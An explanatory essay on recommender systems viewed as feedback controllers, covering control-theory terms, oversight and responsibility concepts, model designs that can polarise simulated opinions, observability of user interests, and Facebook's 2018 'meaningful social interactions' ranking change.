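# Control and responsibility in recommender system feedback loops

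## Recommender loops and the vocabulary of control

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user based on predictions of how that user will react. Video apps, social networks, music services and online shops all depend on such systems. According to *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026), recommended items now make up the overwhelming majority of what people consume on these platforms. This creates a feedback loop, in which recommendations change what people do, the platform records what they do, and the records change later recommendations.

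Engineers have long worked with feedback loops in heating systems, aircraft and power stations. Their concepts assume a system with a boundary, a condition that instruments can measure, and an operator who is responsible for the result. These concepts fit users and companies less well than they fit machines. The fit matters because, when a loop harms someone, courts, regulators and the public look for whoever could have foreseen and prevented the harm.

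### One turn of the loop

A short-video app's catalogue may hold billions of items, too many to examine one by one each time someone opens the app, so the software works in stages. *E2E-GRec* (2025), a paper on training recommenders, describes the usual three. Candidate generation selects a small subset of the catalogue, such as videos that people with similar histories watched. Ranking scores each candidate with a more computationally intensive model, which engineers typically train to raise clicks or dwell time (how long a user stays with an item). Re-ranking then rearranges the list to serve business aims such as diversity, fairness and income.

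De Pasquale and colleagues write the score as *s*(*u*, *i*, *c*), the predicted value of showing item *i* to user *u* in context *c*, which includes things like the time of day and the device. One influential family of models represents each user and each item as a list of numbers. The score is the inner product of the two lists, found by multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results. With two invented dimensions, cookery and football, a user at (0.8, 0.2) and a pasta video at (0.9, 0.1) give a score of 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. Match highlights at (0.1, 0.9) score 0.26, so the pasta video ranks first. Such models typically use between 20 and 100 dimensions, which nobody labels; the training process infers them from past behaviour.

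The user watches the pasta video to the end and skips the next one, and the app logs both reactions. Such records of clicks, likes, comments, shares and viewing time are called engagement. The log contains no reactions to videos the app never showed, so a missing click may mean that the user wasn't interested or never had the chance to click. Items at the top of the list also get attention regardless of their merit. The platform still retrains the model on this log, and pasta videos score higher next time. This can happen quickly. *Monolith* (2022) describes a system that ByteDance, which created TikTok, built for online training, so that a model can learn from users' reactions in real time.

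Some newer designs merge the stages. The model in *OneRec* (2025) generates a whole session's list of videos in a single step. Tencent's *TGR* (2026) is also meant to merge retrieval, ranking and re-ranking, although its ranking component still scores each item. Merging the stages affects how much control staff have, because a tendency spread across the weights of one large model is probably harder to find and change than a diversity rule that they can read and edit in a separate re-ranking stage.

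Users, creators and the platform all take part in the loop. Users decide what to watch, skip, follow and search for, and whether to stay. Creators decide what to make, how long it runs and how to present it. The platform decides what the software records, which quantity the ranking should increase, which rules apply on top and what the screen looks like. This gives the platform less control over the loop than it may seem. *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2023) describes the loop as three linked variables: what users engage with, what the app shows them and what they think. The algorithm determines only the link from engagement to what the app shows. The other two links depend on psychology and many social influences, and both users and creators adjust whenever the platform changes the ranking. The division into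 three parties is not permanent either. *Recommendation as Generation* (2026) combines recommendation with personalised video generation, which would make the platform a creator as well.

### From the thermostat to the video app

A thermostat set to 20 degrees measures the temperature of a room and turns on the heater when the room is too cold. Control theory calls the room the plant, the thing being controlled. The thermostat is the controller, which chooses the input to move the system towards a goal. Heat is the input and the thermometer reading is the output. The state consists of the variables that, together with future inputs, determine how the system will develop. Here it includes the temperature of the walls as well as the air, because warm walls keep giving off heat after the heater stops. An open window is a disturbance, an influence the controller does not choose. The system boundary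 separates what the engineer models as part of the system from outside influences, such as the weather.

Rudolf Kalman, an engineer and mathematician, introduced two more terms around 1960. A system is observable if its state can be worked out from the recorded inputs and outputs. It is controllable if some sequence of inputs can bring it from any starting state to any chosen end state. A second room in the house, perfectly insulated from the first and with no heater or thermometer of its own, is neither observable nor controllable, because readings from the first room carry no information about it and heat from the first room never reaches it.

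| Term | Heated room | Video app |
|---|---|---|
| Plant | The room | Users, creators and the links between them |
| Controller | The thermostat | The recommender |
| State | Temperature of air and walls | Users' interests and habits; creators' plans |
| Input | Heat | The ordered list of videos |
| Output | Thermometer reading | Clicks, viewing time, new uploads |
| Objective | 20 degrees | High predicted engagement |
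| Disturbance | An open window | News, friends, rival apps |
| System boundary | The walls | Open to dispute: the app alone, or also families, schools and other media |
| Observability | Whether readings reveal the temperatures | Whether the logs reveal interests and habits |
| Controllability | Whether the heater can bring about any temperature | Whether recommendations can bring about any set of interests |

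De Pasquale and colleagues write the right-hand column as equations. A user's next state depends on the present state and the recommended content, *x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*x*(*t*), *r*(*t*)), and so does the user's visible reaction, *y*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*), *r*(*t*)). For example, *f* describes how an evening of pasta videos alters a taste for pasta, and *g* describes how that taste turns into clicks. The recommender and the creators get equations of the same form. For simple choices of *f* and *g*, an engineer can check observability by calculation, but nobody knows *f* for real people. The researchers also concede that companies have not traditionally designed recommenders this way, so the control vocabulary is an interpretation of software that engineers built to make predictions.

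The comparison with a control system is already imperfect when it comes to the objective. A thermostat is set to keep the state, room temperature, at a chosen value such as 20 degrees. A recommender that maximises engagement has a goal for the output, clicks, but no target for the state, which is the user's interests. It can therefore change those interests a great deal without anyone having chosen the result, as long as the user keeps clicking.

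A deeper problem is that the plant here, unlike a room heated under a thermostat's control, includes people with their own goals. Some users steer their feeds on purpose, and creators study the ranking and make what it rewards. A creator who switches to a rewarded format is responding to the recommender, which makes the switch different from a disturbance such as someone opening a window in the heated room. An engineer could still class creators' behaviour as a disturbance and leave creators outside the system boundary, but the analysis would then omit the platform's effect on them, which is a reason to hold the platform responsible.

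### The person in charge

The thermostat's owner picks the temperature and notices when the radiator stays cold. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied the industrial version of this role, which he called supervisory control. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) describes people who set a computer's initial conditions, adjust it from time to time and receive information from it, while the computer runs the control loop. The supervisor plans, instructs the computer, monitors it, intervenes when necessary and learns from the result. The simplest example it gives is a lift operator who sees a passenger about to step in and presses the button that reverses the closing door.

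The lift operator has authority over the door through the button, can see the passenger, has a second or two to act, and knows what the door will do if nobody presses anything. The role requires all four of these conditions, which are authority, information, time and a model of the plant. Research on human oversight of AI includes each of them in some form. According to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), oversight is effective if and only if the overseer has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) explains epistemic access as knowledge of the system, its state, the possible interventions and their consequences. People seem to sense when they lack these conditions. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study involving a drone crash, people who had no real choice thought they knew less, and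 saw less connection between their actions and the crash, than people who had one.

Sheridan and Hennessy did not expect real supervision to meet the standards of formal control theory. Nobody fully understands the process, there are as many objectives as there are people, and human action is limited in speed and precision. Operators may also intervene too rarely because the system has always behaved well, or misjudge how strongly to intervene because feedback arrives late. Late feedback looks like a severe problem for a video app, where viewing time appears on a dashboard within hours but a change in users' habits may take months to show, if anyone measures it at all. In *Automation*, a short statement on the field, Sheridan also lists "diffusion and abandonment of responsibility" among the ways automation alienates people from their work.

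Rakova and Chowdhury (2019), in *Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems*, redrew a standard model of one user and one recommender in Sheridan's terms and found that either could be the supervisor. If the user is the supervisor, the recommendations are the display and the clicks are the controls. If the recommender is the supervisor, these roles are reversed. Neither version includes the company's staff, who are the most obvious candidates for supervisor because they can change the objective.

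### Five kinds of feedback loop

A supervisor who wants to intervene needs to know where the loop runs. In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) distinguish five kinds of loop by the part of the process that a decision alters. They illustrate each kind with a simulated platform that has one video and 1,000 users in two groups. The software predicts each user's interest from past clicks, recommends the video if the prediction exceeds 0.5, and retrains after every round.

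A sampling loop changes who uses the system. In the simulation, users who got no recommendation left, and newcomers tended to resemble those who remained. The less interested group shrank from 504 users to 89 after 10,000 steps and stayed there. An individual loop changes the users themselves. A user's interest moved towards the video with each recommendation and away from it with each omission, and the population split into two camps.

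The feature loop changes only the platform's measurements of a user. Its effect here was benign. The software initially underestimated one group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, but accurate new data had removed the error after 50,000 steps. In a machine-learning-model loop, recommendations determine which data the model trains on. The platform received reactions only from users it showed the video to, so it soon predicted the keener group's interest well but took far longer to do so for the other group. An outcome loop changes the user's reaction itself. When a recommendation made a click 20 per cent more likely and its absence made one 20 per cent less likely, the model learned from these altered click rates, and its estimates of real interest ended up about 0.2 too high or too low.

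Pagan and colleagues add that some loops are adversarial, meaning that the people affected act strategically to get better decisions. They also warn against equating positive feedback, which amplifies a change, with instability. A loop with positive feedback can still settle into a stable state, and that state can be a bad one, as in the example of the shrunken group.

These results come from the rules of the simulations, and the split into two camps follows from the assumption that every recommendation shifts interest. When Stray and colleagues reviewed the evidence on real platforms in 2023, studies had found each link of the loop they described in at least some setting, but the effects tended to be small or to depend on context. Researchers had also measured the variables too differently to join the links into one complete loop.

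### Kinds of responsibility

Suppose an engineer at the video app raises the weight on completed views. The app recommends more stunt videos, a creator films a riskier one, and a teenager breaks an arm copying it. There are several answers to who is responsible because "responsible" has several senses. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) distinguish four of them in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, following the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

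Causal responsibility requires only contributing to an outcome, as a necessary element in a set of conditions that together suffice for it. The engineer, the creator, the teenager and the software can all be causally responsible. Role responsibility covers the tasks and duties that come with a position, such as a safety team's duty to review ranking changes. These duties should be clear, achievable and free of conflict with other duties, so one team should not be told both to raise viewing time and to keep it down. Liability is the legal duty to pay compensation or stop the conduct when harm has occurred. To establish negligence in common-law countries, the injured person must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused harm, and that the harm falls within the scope of the duty. Moral responsibility requires that someone helped cause the outcome, could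 have chosen otherwise and could reasonably have foreseen it. Blame also requires that they failed to meet some standard of care.

Accountability is the duty to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. It can begin before any harm occurs, as when a regulator demands an explanation of a planned ranking change. Porter and colleagues use "moral accountability" more narrowly, to mean deserving blame, and leave largely implicit whom one answers to.

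The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in 1980. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson held that individuals still answer for their own contributions, and that blaming only the person at the top or the organisation as a whole is not enough. Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computing in 1996 as one of four barriers to accountability. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) summarises the other three: developers treat bugs as unavoidable, people blame the computer, and software firms own their products without accepting liability for them. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), by Cooper, Laufer, Nissenbaum and colleagues, finds that machine learning raises new difficulties with all four barriers. In a recommender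 system, users contribute to the results too, because their clicks help to train it. The opposite mistake is to put all the blame on the person closest to the failure. Porter and colleagues cite the safety driver of the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, who alone carried criminal liability despite well-documented engineering failures.

The responsibility gap, which the philosopher Andreas Matthias described in 2004, would remain even if only one person built and ran the system. A machine that keeps learning in use can come to behave in ways that its maker and operator could not predict. Matthias argued that if responsibility requires knowledge and control, nobody meets those conditions for what such a machine does. The argument is strong for single recommendations, because no employee foresaw that a particular video would reach a particular teenager. It is weaker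 for patterns of recommendations, because the company chose to deploy a learning system, chose its objective, and could reasonably foresee that rewarding completed views would favour whatever keeps people watching. The knowledge condition in Porter and colleagues requires only reasonable foresight, so much of the gap closes when the question is about the objective instead of a single output.

Three questions help sort out these difficulties in a particular case: where the system's boundary lies, who can observe its state, and who operates it. The boundary determines whether a creator's new habits count as an effect of the recommender or as an outside influence. A company's logs may record what users clicked but not what has happened to them, and outsiders often lack even the logs. The operator is the person or body that can change how the recommender works and has to answer for it, but this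 power and duty may be split. The engineers who can alter the ranking may work for one company while another is legally responsible.

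## A recommender designed as a feedback controller

When control theorists design a recommender, they settle the questions of boundary, observation and operator by assumption. Their equations specify what belongs to the system, they usually treat users' opinions as known, and one designer chooses the objective. If a design fails even under these unusually favourable conditions, missing data and divided management cannot be the cause.

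In 2012, Tamas Jambor, Jun Wang and Neal Lathia used a PID controller, a type common in industry, to keep the accuracy of a recommender's predictions near a set level. The controller adjusted how many new training samples the model received, based on the present error, the errors accumulated so far and how fast the error was changing. More recent designs have targets that concern users and creators rather than the software.

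### Controlling exposure

De Pasquale and colleagues include users, the recommender and creators in the system boundary. An invented example shows why creators belong inside it. A platform has 210 users, in two groups of 100 and one of 10, and shows each user the work of one of three creators. On a scale from 0 to 1, Creator 1 has a relevance of 0.9 for both large groups and Creator 2 has a relevance of 0.9 for the small group. Nobody much likes Creator 3. Ranking by relevance gives Creator 1 200 recommendations and Creator 2 the other ten, about 5 per cent of the total. Creators in the example tend to leave if they get less than 10 per cent, so Creator 2 almost certainly leaves, and the small group's best remaining choice has a relevance of 0.2. The ranking gave every user the best match at the time, but by driving Creator 2 away it left the ten users in the small group much worse off. An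 engineer who had put creators outside the boundary would have recorded the departure as a disturbance, not as an effect of the ranking.

Guaranteeing every creator a minimum of just over 10 per cent keeps Creator 2, but it also recommends Creator 3's work to people who do not want it. De Pasquale and colleagues therefore try a guarantee proportional to relevance, which keeps Creator 2 without promoting Creator 3. They add that the plain minimum may be better if Creator 3 is the only source of some viewpoint.

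A platform can meet an exposure target over a day by using the proportional part of a PID controller, which is the simplest part. It adds a bonus to each item's score in proportion to how far the item's group has fallen behind schedule. The bonus is the shortfall multiplied by a factor called the gain. Suppose a group of creators should receive 100 exposures over 1,000 rounds of recommendations. Halfway through, it should have 50 but has 30. With a gain of 0.01, the shortfall of 20 adds 0.2 to the score of each of the group's items, so a video that scored 0.26 now scores 0.46. The bonus disappears once the group catches up. Engineers first used this method as a rule of thumb, and later work derived it from the problem of maximising relevance subject to exposure targets.

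This controller doesn't require a theory of how people change, because its state is the number of exposures so far, which the platform counts itself. Someone still has to set the target, which De Pasquale and colleagues treat as a separate, slower problem because the effects on users and creators take months or longer to appear.

### Adding a recommender to an opinion model

A controller that aims to steer people's opinions needs a model of how those opinions change. One common choice is the model that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. In this model, each person's next opinion is a weighted average of the current opinions in their network and their own initial opinion. The weight on the initial opinion measures how stubborn the person is.

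Sprenger, De Pasquale and colleagues (2024), in *Control Strategies for Recommendation Systems in Social Networks*, add the recommender to this network as an artificial user, whose opinion is the position expressed by the item it recommends. The model becomes

*x*(*t*+1) = *Ax*(*t*) + *Bu*(*t*) + *Λx*(0).

The list *x*(*t*) contains every user's opinion at step *t*, and *u*(*t*) is the position of the recommended item. The matrix *A* holds the users' influence on one another, *B* holds the recommender's influence on each user, and *Λ* holds the users' stubbornness.

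A one-user example with invented numbers shows how the recommender's choices affect the user's opinion. The opinion *x* runs from −1 to 1, with 0 as neutral, and follows the rule *x*(*t*+1) = 0.2*x*(0) + 0.5*x*(*t*) + 0.3*u*(*t*), where *u* is the position of the recommended item. The recommender sets *u* = *kx*, so the gain *k* determines how extreme the item is compared with the user. Once the opinion stops changing, *x* = 0.2*x*(0) + (0.5 + 0.3*k*)*x*, so *x* = 0.2*x*(0)/(0.5 − 0.3*k*).

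| Gain *k* | Recommended item | Where the opinion settles | With *x*(0) = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Always neutral | 0.4*x*(0) | 0.20 |
| 1 | Matches the user | *x*(0) | 0.50 |
| 1.2 | 20 per cent more extreme than the user | About 1.43*x*(0) | 0.71 |
| 5/3 | Two-thirds more extreme | Nowhere | Grows by 0.10 at every step |
| 2 | Twice as extreme | Nowhere | Grows by 0.15, then by 10 per cent more at each step |

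A small exaggeration moves the user a limited distance. At *k* = 5/3, the pull of the recommendations cancels the pull back towards neutral, and above that value the user's movement away from neutral speeds up. Only a user who starts at exactly 0 stays there.

The videos in a real catalogue can only be so extreme. If the recommended position cannot go beyond 1, the user who starts at 0.5 ends at 0.8 for any gain of 5/3 or more. If the recommender shows only videos at −1, the same user ends at −0.4. Steady recommendations between −1 and 1 can bring this user to rest at any point from −0.4 to 0.8, but not outside that range. The user is still controllable in Kalman's sense, because his definition puts no limit on the input. Sprenger and colleagues derive the same kind of range for whole networks and suggest it as a measure of how open a group of users is to manipulation.

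Their own recommender is designed to maximize only engagement, which they assume is highest when the item is closest to the user's opinion, measured by squared distance. For a single user, the best gain would be 1, which leaves the opinion where it started. With many users, the recommender cannot match every opinion, because it shows everyone the same item at each step, as a television channel does.

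Sprenger and colleagues compare two ways of choosing the item. The simple controller recommends the average opinion, so it uses only users' current opinions. The planning controller also uses *A*, *B* and *Λ*. It predicts opinions 50 steps ahead, takes the best first step and then plans again. In 1,000 simulated networks of 20 users each, the planning controller outperformed the simple one every time, but by small margins. Both moved opinions by similar amounts. In the sparsest networks, which contained a quarter of all possible links, the average opinion ended only 0.5 per cent away from its value without a recommender. The largest shift was 92.5 per cent with the planning controller and 91.6 per cent with the simple one. These maxima are hard to interpret because the researchers divide each shift by what the opinion would have been without a recommender. On their scale from 0 to 1, a move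 from 0.02 to 0.0385 counts as 92.5 per cent.

A smaller simulation gives a more troubling result. Five moderate users have initial opinions between 0.59 and 0.83, and a sixth holds the extreme opinion 0 and never changes. The moderates ignore this radical entirely, so the radical can influence them only through a recommender. Both controllers pull the moderates towards the radical, although neither was given a political aim. The planner, which has the better model of people, does so more strongly, because one item can suit everybody only if their opinions are alike, and only the moderates' opinions can change. Its engagement result is 57 per cent better than the simple controller's, and it shifts opinions by 24.9 per cent more on average.

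### When the reward for engagement is too high

In *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (Mariano and Frasca, 2026), the recommender chooses a position for each user on each topic instead of broadcasting a single one to everyone. The position can be any number, however extreme. Each opinion changes continuously under the influence of the recommendation, the user's neighbours, the user's inner belief and the user's opinions on related topics.

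The designer sums penalties over an infinite time horizon. Engagement lowers the total, while extreme opinions and departures from the opinions people would have held without the recommender raise it. The designer also penalises forceful recommendations, differences between what neighbours see, and mismatches between a recommendation and the user's current opinion.

Because the opinion equations are linear and the costs are quadratic, engineers call this a linear-quadratic problem. The standard method is to solve a matrix equation called the Riccati equation. In well-behaved cases, the solution gives the optimal feedback law, which makes each recommendation a fixed weighted sum of current opinions plus a constant. The designer chooses the costs and calculates the gains from them, rather than picking a gain such as 1.2 by hand.

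Mariano and Frasca measure engagement by the product of opinion and recommendation, *xu*, whereas Sprenger and colleagues use the distance between them, with a smaller distance meaning more engagement. In the one-user example with *x*(0) = 0.5, raising the gain from 1 to 1.2 raises the eventual product from 0.25 to 0.61, but the squared distance only from 0 to 0.02. Exaggerating the user's opinion therefore increases engagement substantially by the product measure and reduces it slightly by the distance measure.

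The other penalties have to hold this reward in check. Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, an earlier conference version, leave out the mismatch penalty, which makes the condition easier to follow. Apart from the term for the user's baseline, the cost for one user and one topic is

*qx*² − *wxu* + *ru*²

at each moment. The weight *q* penalises extreme and altered opinions, *w* rewards engagement and *r* penalises forceful recommendations. A recommender that looked only at the present would choose *u* = (*w*/2*r*)*x*, so *w*/2*r* is the gain of the earlier example. Putting this choice back into the cost leaves (*q* − *w*²/4*r*)*x*². If *q* is larger than *w*²/4*r*, extreme opinions are costly, and standard theory guarantees an optimal policy that keeps opinions stable. If *q* is smaller, the cost falls as the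 opinion becomes more extreme. With *r* = 1, for example, an engagement weight of 2.4 gives a gain of 1.2, and *q* has to exceed 1.44.

With a mismatch penalty *c*, the condition becomes *q* + *c* > (*w* + 2*c*)²/4(*r* + *c*). For many users and topics, Mariano and Frasca use a cautious test that compares the smallest penalties with the largest engagement weight. A design that fails this test loses the guarantee but may still behave well.

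They construct five designs outside the safe region, and each goes wrong. One lies exactly on the region's boundary. With its two topics separated for simplicity, and with *w* = 6, *q* = 9 and *r* = 1, the cost reduces to (*u* − 3*x*)². This is zero whenever the recommendation is three times as extreme as the user's opinion, however extreme that opinion has become, so the optimal policy is to recommend 3*x* forever. With the pulls in their example, the opinion then doubles about every 0.7 units of time while the cost stays at zero.

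Another design has no best policy, because the total cost keeps falling as the recommender lets an opinion fade more slowly. For an opinion that starts at 1, a fading rate of 0.1 gives a cost of −0.95, and a rate of 0.01 gives −0.995. The cost approaches −1 but never reaches it, since stopping the fading completely gives a cost of 0.

The largest example has ten users who all influence one another equally. Under the optimal feedback, the differences between them remain bounded on both topics, but their average opinion on one topic grows without limit. A dashboard that tracked only disagreement between users would not show this growth. The example extends a simpler one-user design in which the optimal policy also leaves one topic unstable. In the fifth design, no constant correction can offset the steady influence of the users' own beliefs, so no feedback law of the intended form exists.

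The designer caused these failures by choosing the weights. In each case, the controller calculated correctly and followed its instructions. Mariano and Frasca therefore describe their condition as a guardrail to apply when setting weights. An engineer could check the condition before launch, which would satisfy the foresight part of moral responsibility, provided the model resembles the people it describes.

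### Reading interests from clicks

The feedback laws need the users' opinions as input. Sprenger and colleagues assume that a platform can estimate all of them from clicks and comments, and Mariano and Frasca give their controller access to the full state. Kalman's observability test shows how strong these assumptions are.

A hypothetical user's clicks come from interest, which the user would endorse on reflection, and habit, which produces clicks whether or not the user would endorse them. The click record shows only the sum of the two. Without new influences, both fall each week to 0.9 of their previous value. A user who starts with interest 0.8 and habit 0.2 produces readings of 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on. A user who starts with interest 0.2 and habit 0.8 produces the same readings, so even a longer record cannot distinguish the two users.

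The test uses a matrix to express this. The first row, (1, 1), turns the state into the first reading, and the second row, (0.9, 0.9), turns it into the second. The second row is 0.9 times the first, so it adds no information. The rank of a matrix is the number of rows that add information. This matrix has rank 1, but the state has two parts, so the system is not observable.

If habit instead fades by a factor of 0.5, the first reading is still 1 for both users, but the second is 0.82 for the interested user and 0.58 for the habitual one. The rows are now (1, 1) and (0.9, 0.5), so the rank is 2 and an engineer can calculate both parts of the state. Subtracting half the first reading from the second and dividing by 0.4 gives the interest, which is 0.32/0.4 = 0.8 for the interested user.

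A rank of 2 does not guarantee a usable answer. If habit faded by a factor of 0.88, the engineer would have to divide by 0.02, so an error of 0.01 in one reading would change the estimated interest by 0.5. The calculation also requires knowing the two fading rates, and learning them from the same clicks is a harder problem.

A survey that measures interest directly adds the row (1, 0). The rank is then 2 even when both parts fade equally, because subtracting an interest of 0.8 from a click reading of 1 gives 0.2 for habit. Survey answers also contain errors, but experiments on Twitter found that what people click can differ from what they say they want, and the platform needs to measure that difference. A company that sees only clicks may not know whether it is feeding an interest or a compulsion, but this ignorance is a weaker excuse if the company could have asked and chose not to.

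### When the record depends on the ranking

In the interest and habit example, the recommendations do not affect what the engineer can learn about the user from the readings, which is typical of linear models. If a known recommendation adds a known amount to the clicks, the engineer can subtract that amount, and the same information about the user remains regardless of what the platform showed.

A real app gets no reactions to videos it never showed, a gap that De Pasquale and colleagues call exposure bias. Suppose the chance of a click equals the user's interest in cookery when the app shows a pasta video, and the user's interest in football when it shows match highlights. The equation multiplies each interest by 1 if the app shows its topic and by 0 if it does not. If neither interest affects the other, an app that shows only pasta videos gets the same records from two users whose interest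 in cookery is 0.8, even if one has an interest in football of 0.1 and the other 0.9. Showing both topics makes both interests observable, so whether a user is observable depends on the ranking, even when the user's equations stay the same.

The controller thus partly determines what it can observe. This also limits what a log can prove in a dispute. For example, records from the pasta-only app cannot show that its users had no interest in football.

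One remedy is to occasionally recommend something different. De Pasquale and colleagues point out that variety improves learning when the recommender is uncertain about a user. In their simulation of 100 users over 30 steps, averaged over 200 runs, more random recommendations reduced both polarisation and engagement. They regard pure randomness as a crude remedy and suggest recommending items that introduce a new viewpoint but otherwise match the user's tastes.

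Learning algorithms face this choice constantly. In *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025) study a bandit algorithm, which some news and music services use. It picks an item, observes the reaction and updates its estimate of the user. It exploits when it picks what already looks best, and explores when it tries something less certain. The algorithm assumes that preferences are fixed, but in the model users' preferences move towards what it recommends. Under certain conditions it still learned the population's preferences correctly, and algorithms that exploited more could polarise those preferences. Accurate predictions are therefore no evidence that a recommender has left its users' preferences unchanged, because those preferences may have moved towards the predictions.

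Lankireddy and colleagues call such effects unintended because the algorithm does not represent its own influence. That description fits the software, but its engineers can know that recommendations change tastes, and they decided to leave that out of the algorithm.

### What the method takes for granted

All the designs depend on equations that describe people correctly, and the researchers acknowledge that such equations are a long way off. Sprenger and colleagues consider it virtually impossible to determine the exact matrices for most user networks, and treat their planner as a benchmark that nobody could build in practice. The radical's stubbornness, which gave the planner its advantage, would also be hard to infer, they write. Mariano and Frasca assume a known and unchanging network, whereas a real platform would have to estimate changing links from sparse and noisy data. According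 to De Pasquale and colleagues, the field has few validated models and little data that follows people over time or shows what they would have done under other recommendations.

Small errors in the equations can cause large errors in the predicted opinion. Suppose the designer of the one-user example chooses a gain of 1.2 and expects the opinion to settle at 1.43 times its starting value. But the user is slightly more impressionable than the designer assumed, with a weight of 0.4 on recommendations instead of 0.3, and 0.1 on the initial opinion instead of 0.2. With these weights, the formula gives a resting point of five times the starting value. If recommendations cannot go beyond 1, a user who starts at 0.5 ends at 0.9 instead of the expected 0.71.

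Simulations that are closer to a real platform give another reason for caution. In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) started from purchases by 1,021 Amazon customers and listening records from 366 users of the music service Last.fm. At each choice, a simulated user either took an item from the recommended list, with a probability called the adoption rate, or chose independently. The researchers periodically retrained the recommender on these choices and repeated the simulation with several kinds of algorithm.

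In a comparison of final results at different adoption rates, each person's consumption appeared more varied when recommendations were used more. But when the adoption rate was held fixed, individual variety fell over time with every algorithm and on both datasets. The adoption rate mainly affected the starting level. A platform that compared only the final results would therefore have wrongly concluded that variety was increasing. Total demand often became more concentrated on popular items, though this varied with the algorithm and the type of product.

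These results also depend on assumptions about people. When users in the simulation chose independently, 80 per cent of their options came from generally popular items and their own past choices, so some of the narrowing may come from this rule. Barlacchi and colleagues add retraining to the control models, so the controller itself keeps changing, and the feedback law in use may differ from the one an engineer checked two months earlier.

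The optimal feedback law also relies on a single designer with access to every user's opinions, since a recommendation to one user can depend on the opinions of all the others. Mariano and Frasca note that such centralised control may be unrealistic for a large platform, and they are working on versions that use local information. Those versions would still need a coordinator, which is a further difficulty on networks such as Mastodon that have no single operator.

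The designers also disagree on the objective. Sprenger and colleagues reward closeness, while Mariano and Frasca reward a product that grows with extremity, and both call it engagement. Neither formula covers people who respond most to what enrages them, a complication that De Pasquale and colleagues acknowledge. The penalties are just as open to dispute, because a designer who penalises extreme opinions has to decide which opinion counts as zero. The penalty is also the same for a user whose views have changed for good reasons as for one who has been drawn into a conspiracy theory. Mariano and Frasca treat the weights as fixed parameters of the design. A designer can use their method to calculate how a set of weights would affect the modelled users, but it leaves open who should choose the weights and whether the users have any say.

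## Facebook's 2018 ranking change

In late 2017, Facebook's staff had little more than a month to choose weights for the News Feed, the ranked stream of posts that people see when they open Facebook. Mariano and Frasca leave weights of this kind to the designer. Comments, likes and reshares had declined during the year, and the number of personal posts had been falling for much longer. Some in the company feared that users would eventually stop using Facebook.

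On 11 January 2018, Facebook announced that its News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Adam Mosseri, who ran the feed, explained in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018) that the software would predict which posts people would want to discuss with their friends and show those higher. Publishers and businesses would get less space. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, presented the change as good for users' well-being and said he expected them to spend less time on Facebook. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation, reported that internal memos gave a fall in comments as a further reason, which Zuckerberg had not mentioned.

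The memos became public because Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed a large collection of internal documents in 2021. A former employee told the journalist Casey Newton, in *The Facebook Papers' missing piece*, that most of the documents are posts and comment threads from the company's internal network. A memo is therefore good evidence of what its author found or believed, but the company may have concluded something else.

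### Thirty points for a comment

*Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* (2021), by Rachel Metz of CNN, gives the scale for the first half of 2018. A like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text earned 5, and a "significant" comment, meaning one with at least five different tokens (roughly, words), earned 30. The two reports differ on replies to event invitations. Metz gives 15 points, while Hagey and Horwitz give 30 for the most valuable kind.

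Suppose one post gets 400 likes and 5 significant comments, and another gets 100 likes and 60 significant comments. At 1 point per like and 30 per significant comment, the first scores 400 + 5 × 30 = 550 and the second scores 100 + 60 × 30 = 1,900. Facebook could also multiply the total by 0.5 if the people involved only belonged to the same group, or by 0.3 if they were strangers. Even if the second post's reactions all came from strangers and the first post's came from friends and counted in full, the second would still lead by 570 to 550. The formula ignores the content of the comments, so insults earn as many points as congratulations.

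Staff used these points to measure success, and the feed favoured posts that the software predicted would earn points. To set the point values, staff surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which reactions they found meaningful to give and receive. They also analysed experiments in which some posts got slightly more likes or comments than usual, and estimated how many new posts the extra attention would lead people to write. Jenna Burrell, research director at the nonprofit Data & Society, pointed out to Metz that the internal note does not mention asking users about the content of posts or comments.

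The change initially did what the company wanted. It slowed the decline in comments, and a research note from November 2019 credits it with increases in daily users and revenue during 2018. But by April 2018 it was reducing daily use on Android phones in India, and in early 2019 the ranking team concluded that optimising for MSI no longer increased visits.

### How publishers and parties responded

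In autumn 2018, Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain that the new ranking rewarded divisive posts. His example was a BuzzFeed list of things that "almost all white people are guilty of saying", which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. He wrote that it was hard to reach people with posts about self-care and animals, and that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform."

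BuzzFeed had lost 13 per cent of its traffic in the first half of 2018, so Peretti had a commercial reason to complain. But Facebook's own researchers found something similar. In November 2018, one of them reported that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they had more negative comments, as did posts linking to 13 other popular publishers and sites. The researcher warned that some publishers would exploit this.

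Political parties described the same incentive to two Facebook researchers, according to the researchers' internal report from April 2019. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half positive and half negative to 80 per cent negative, and attributed the shift to the ranking change. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. The researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Taiwan and India.

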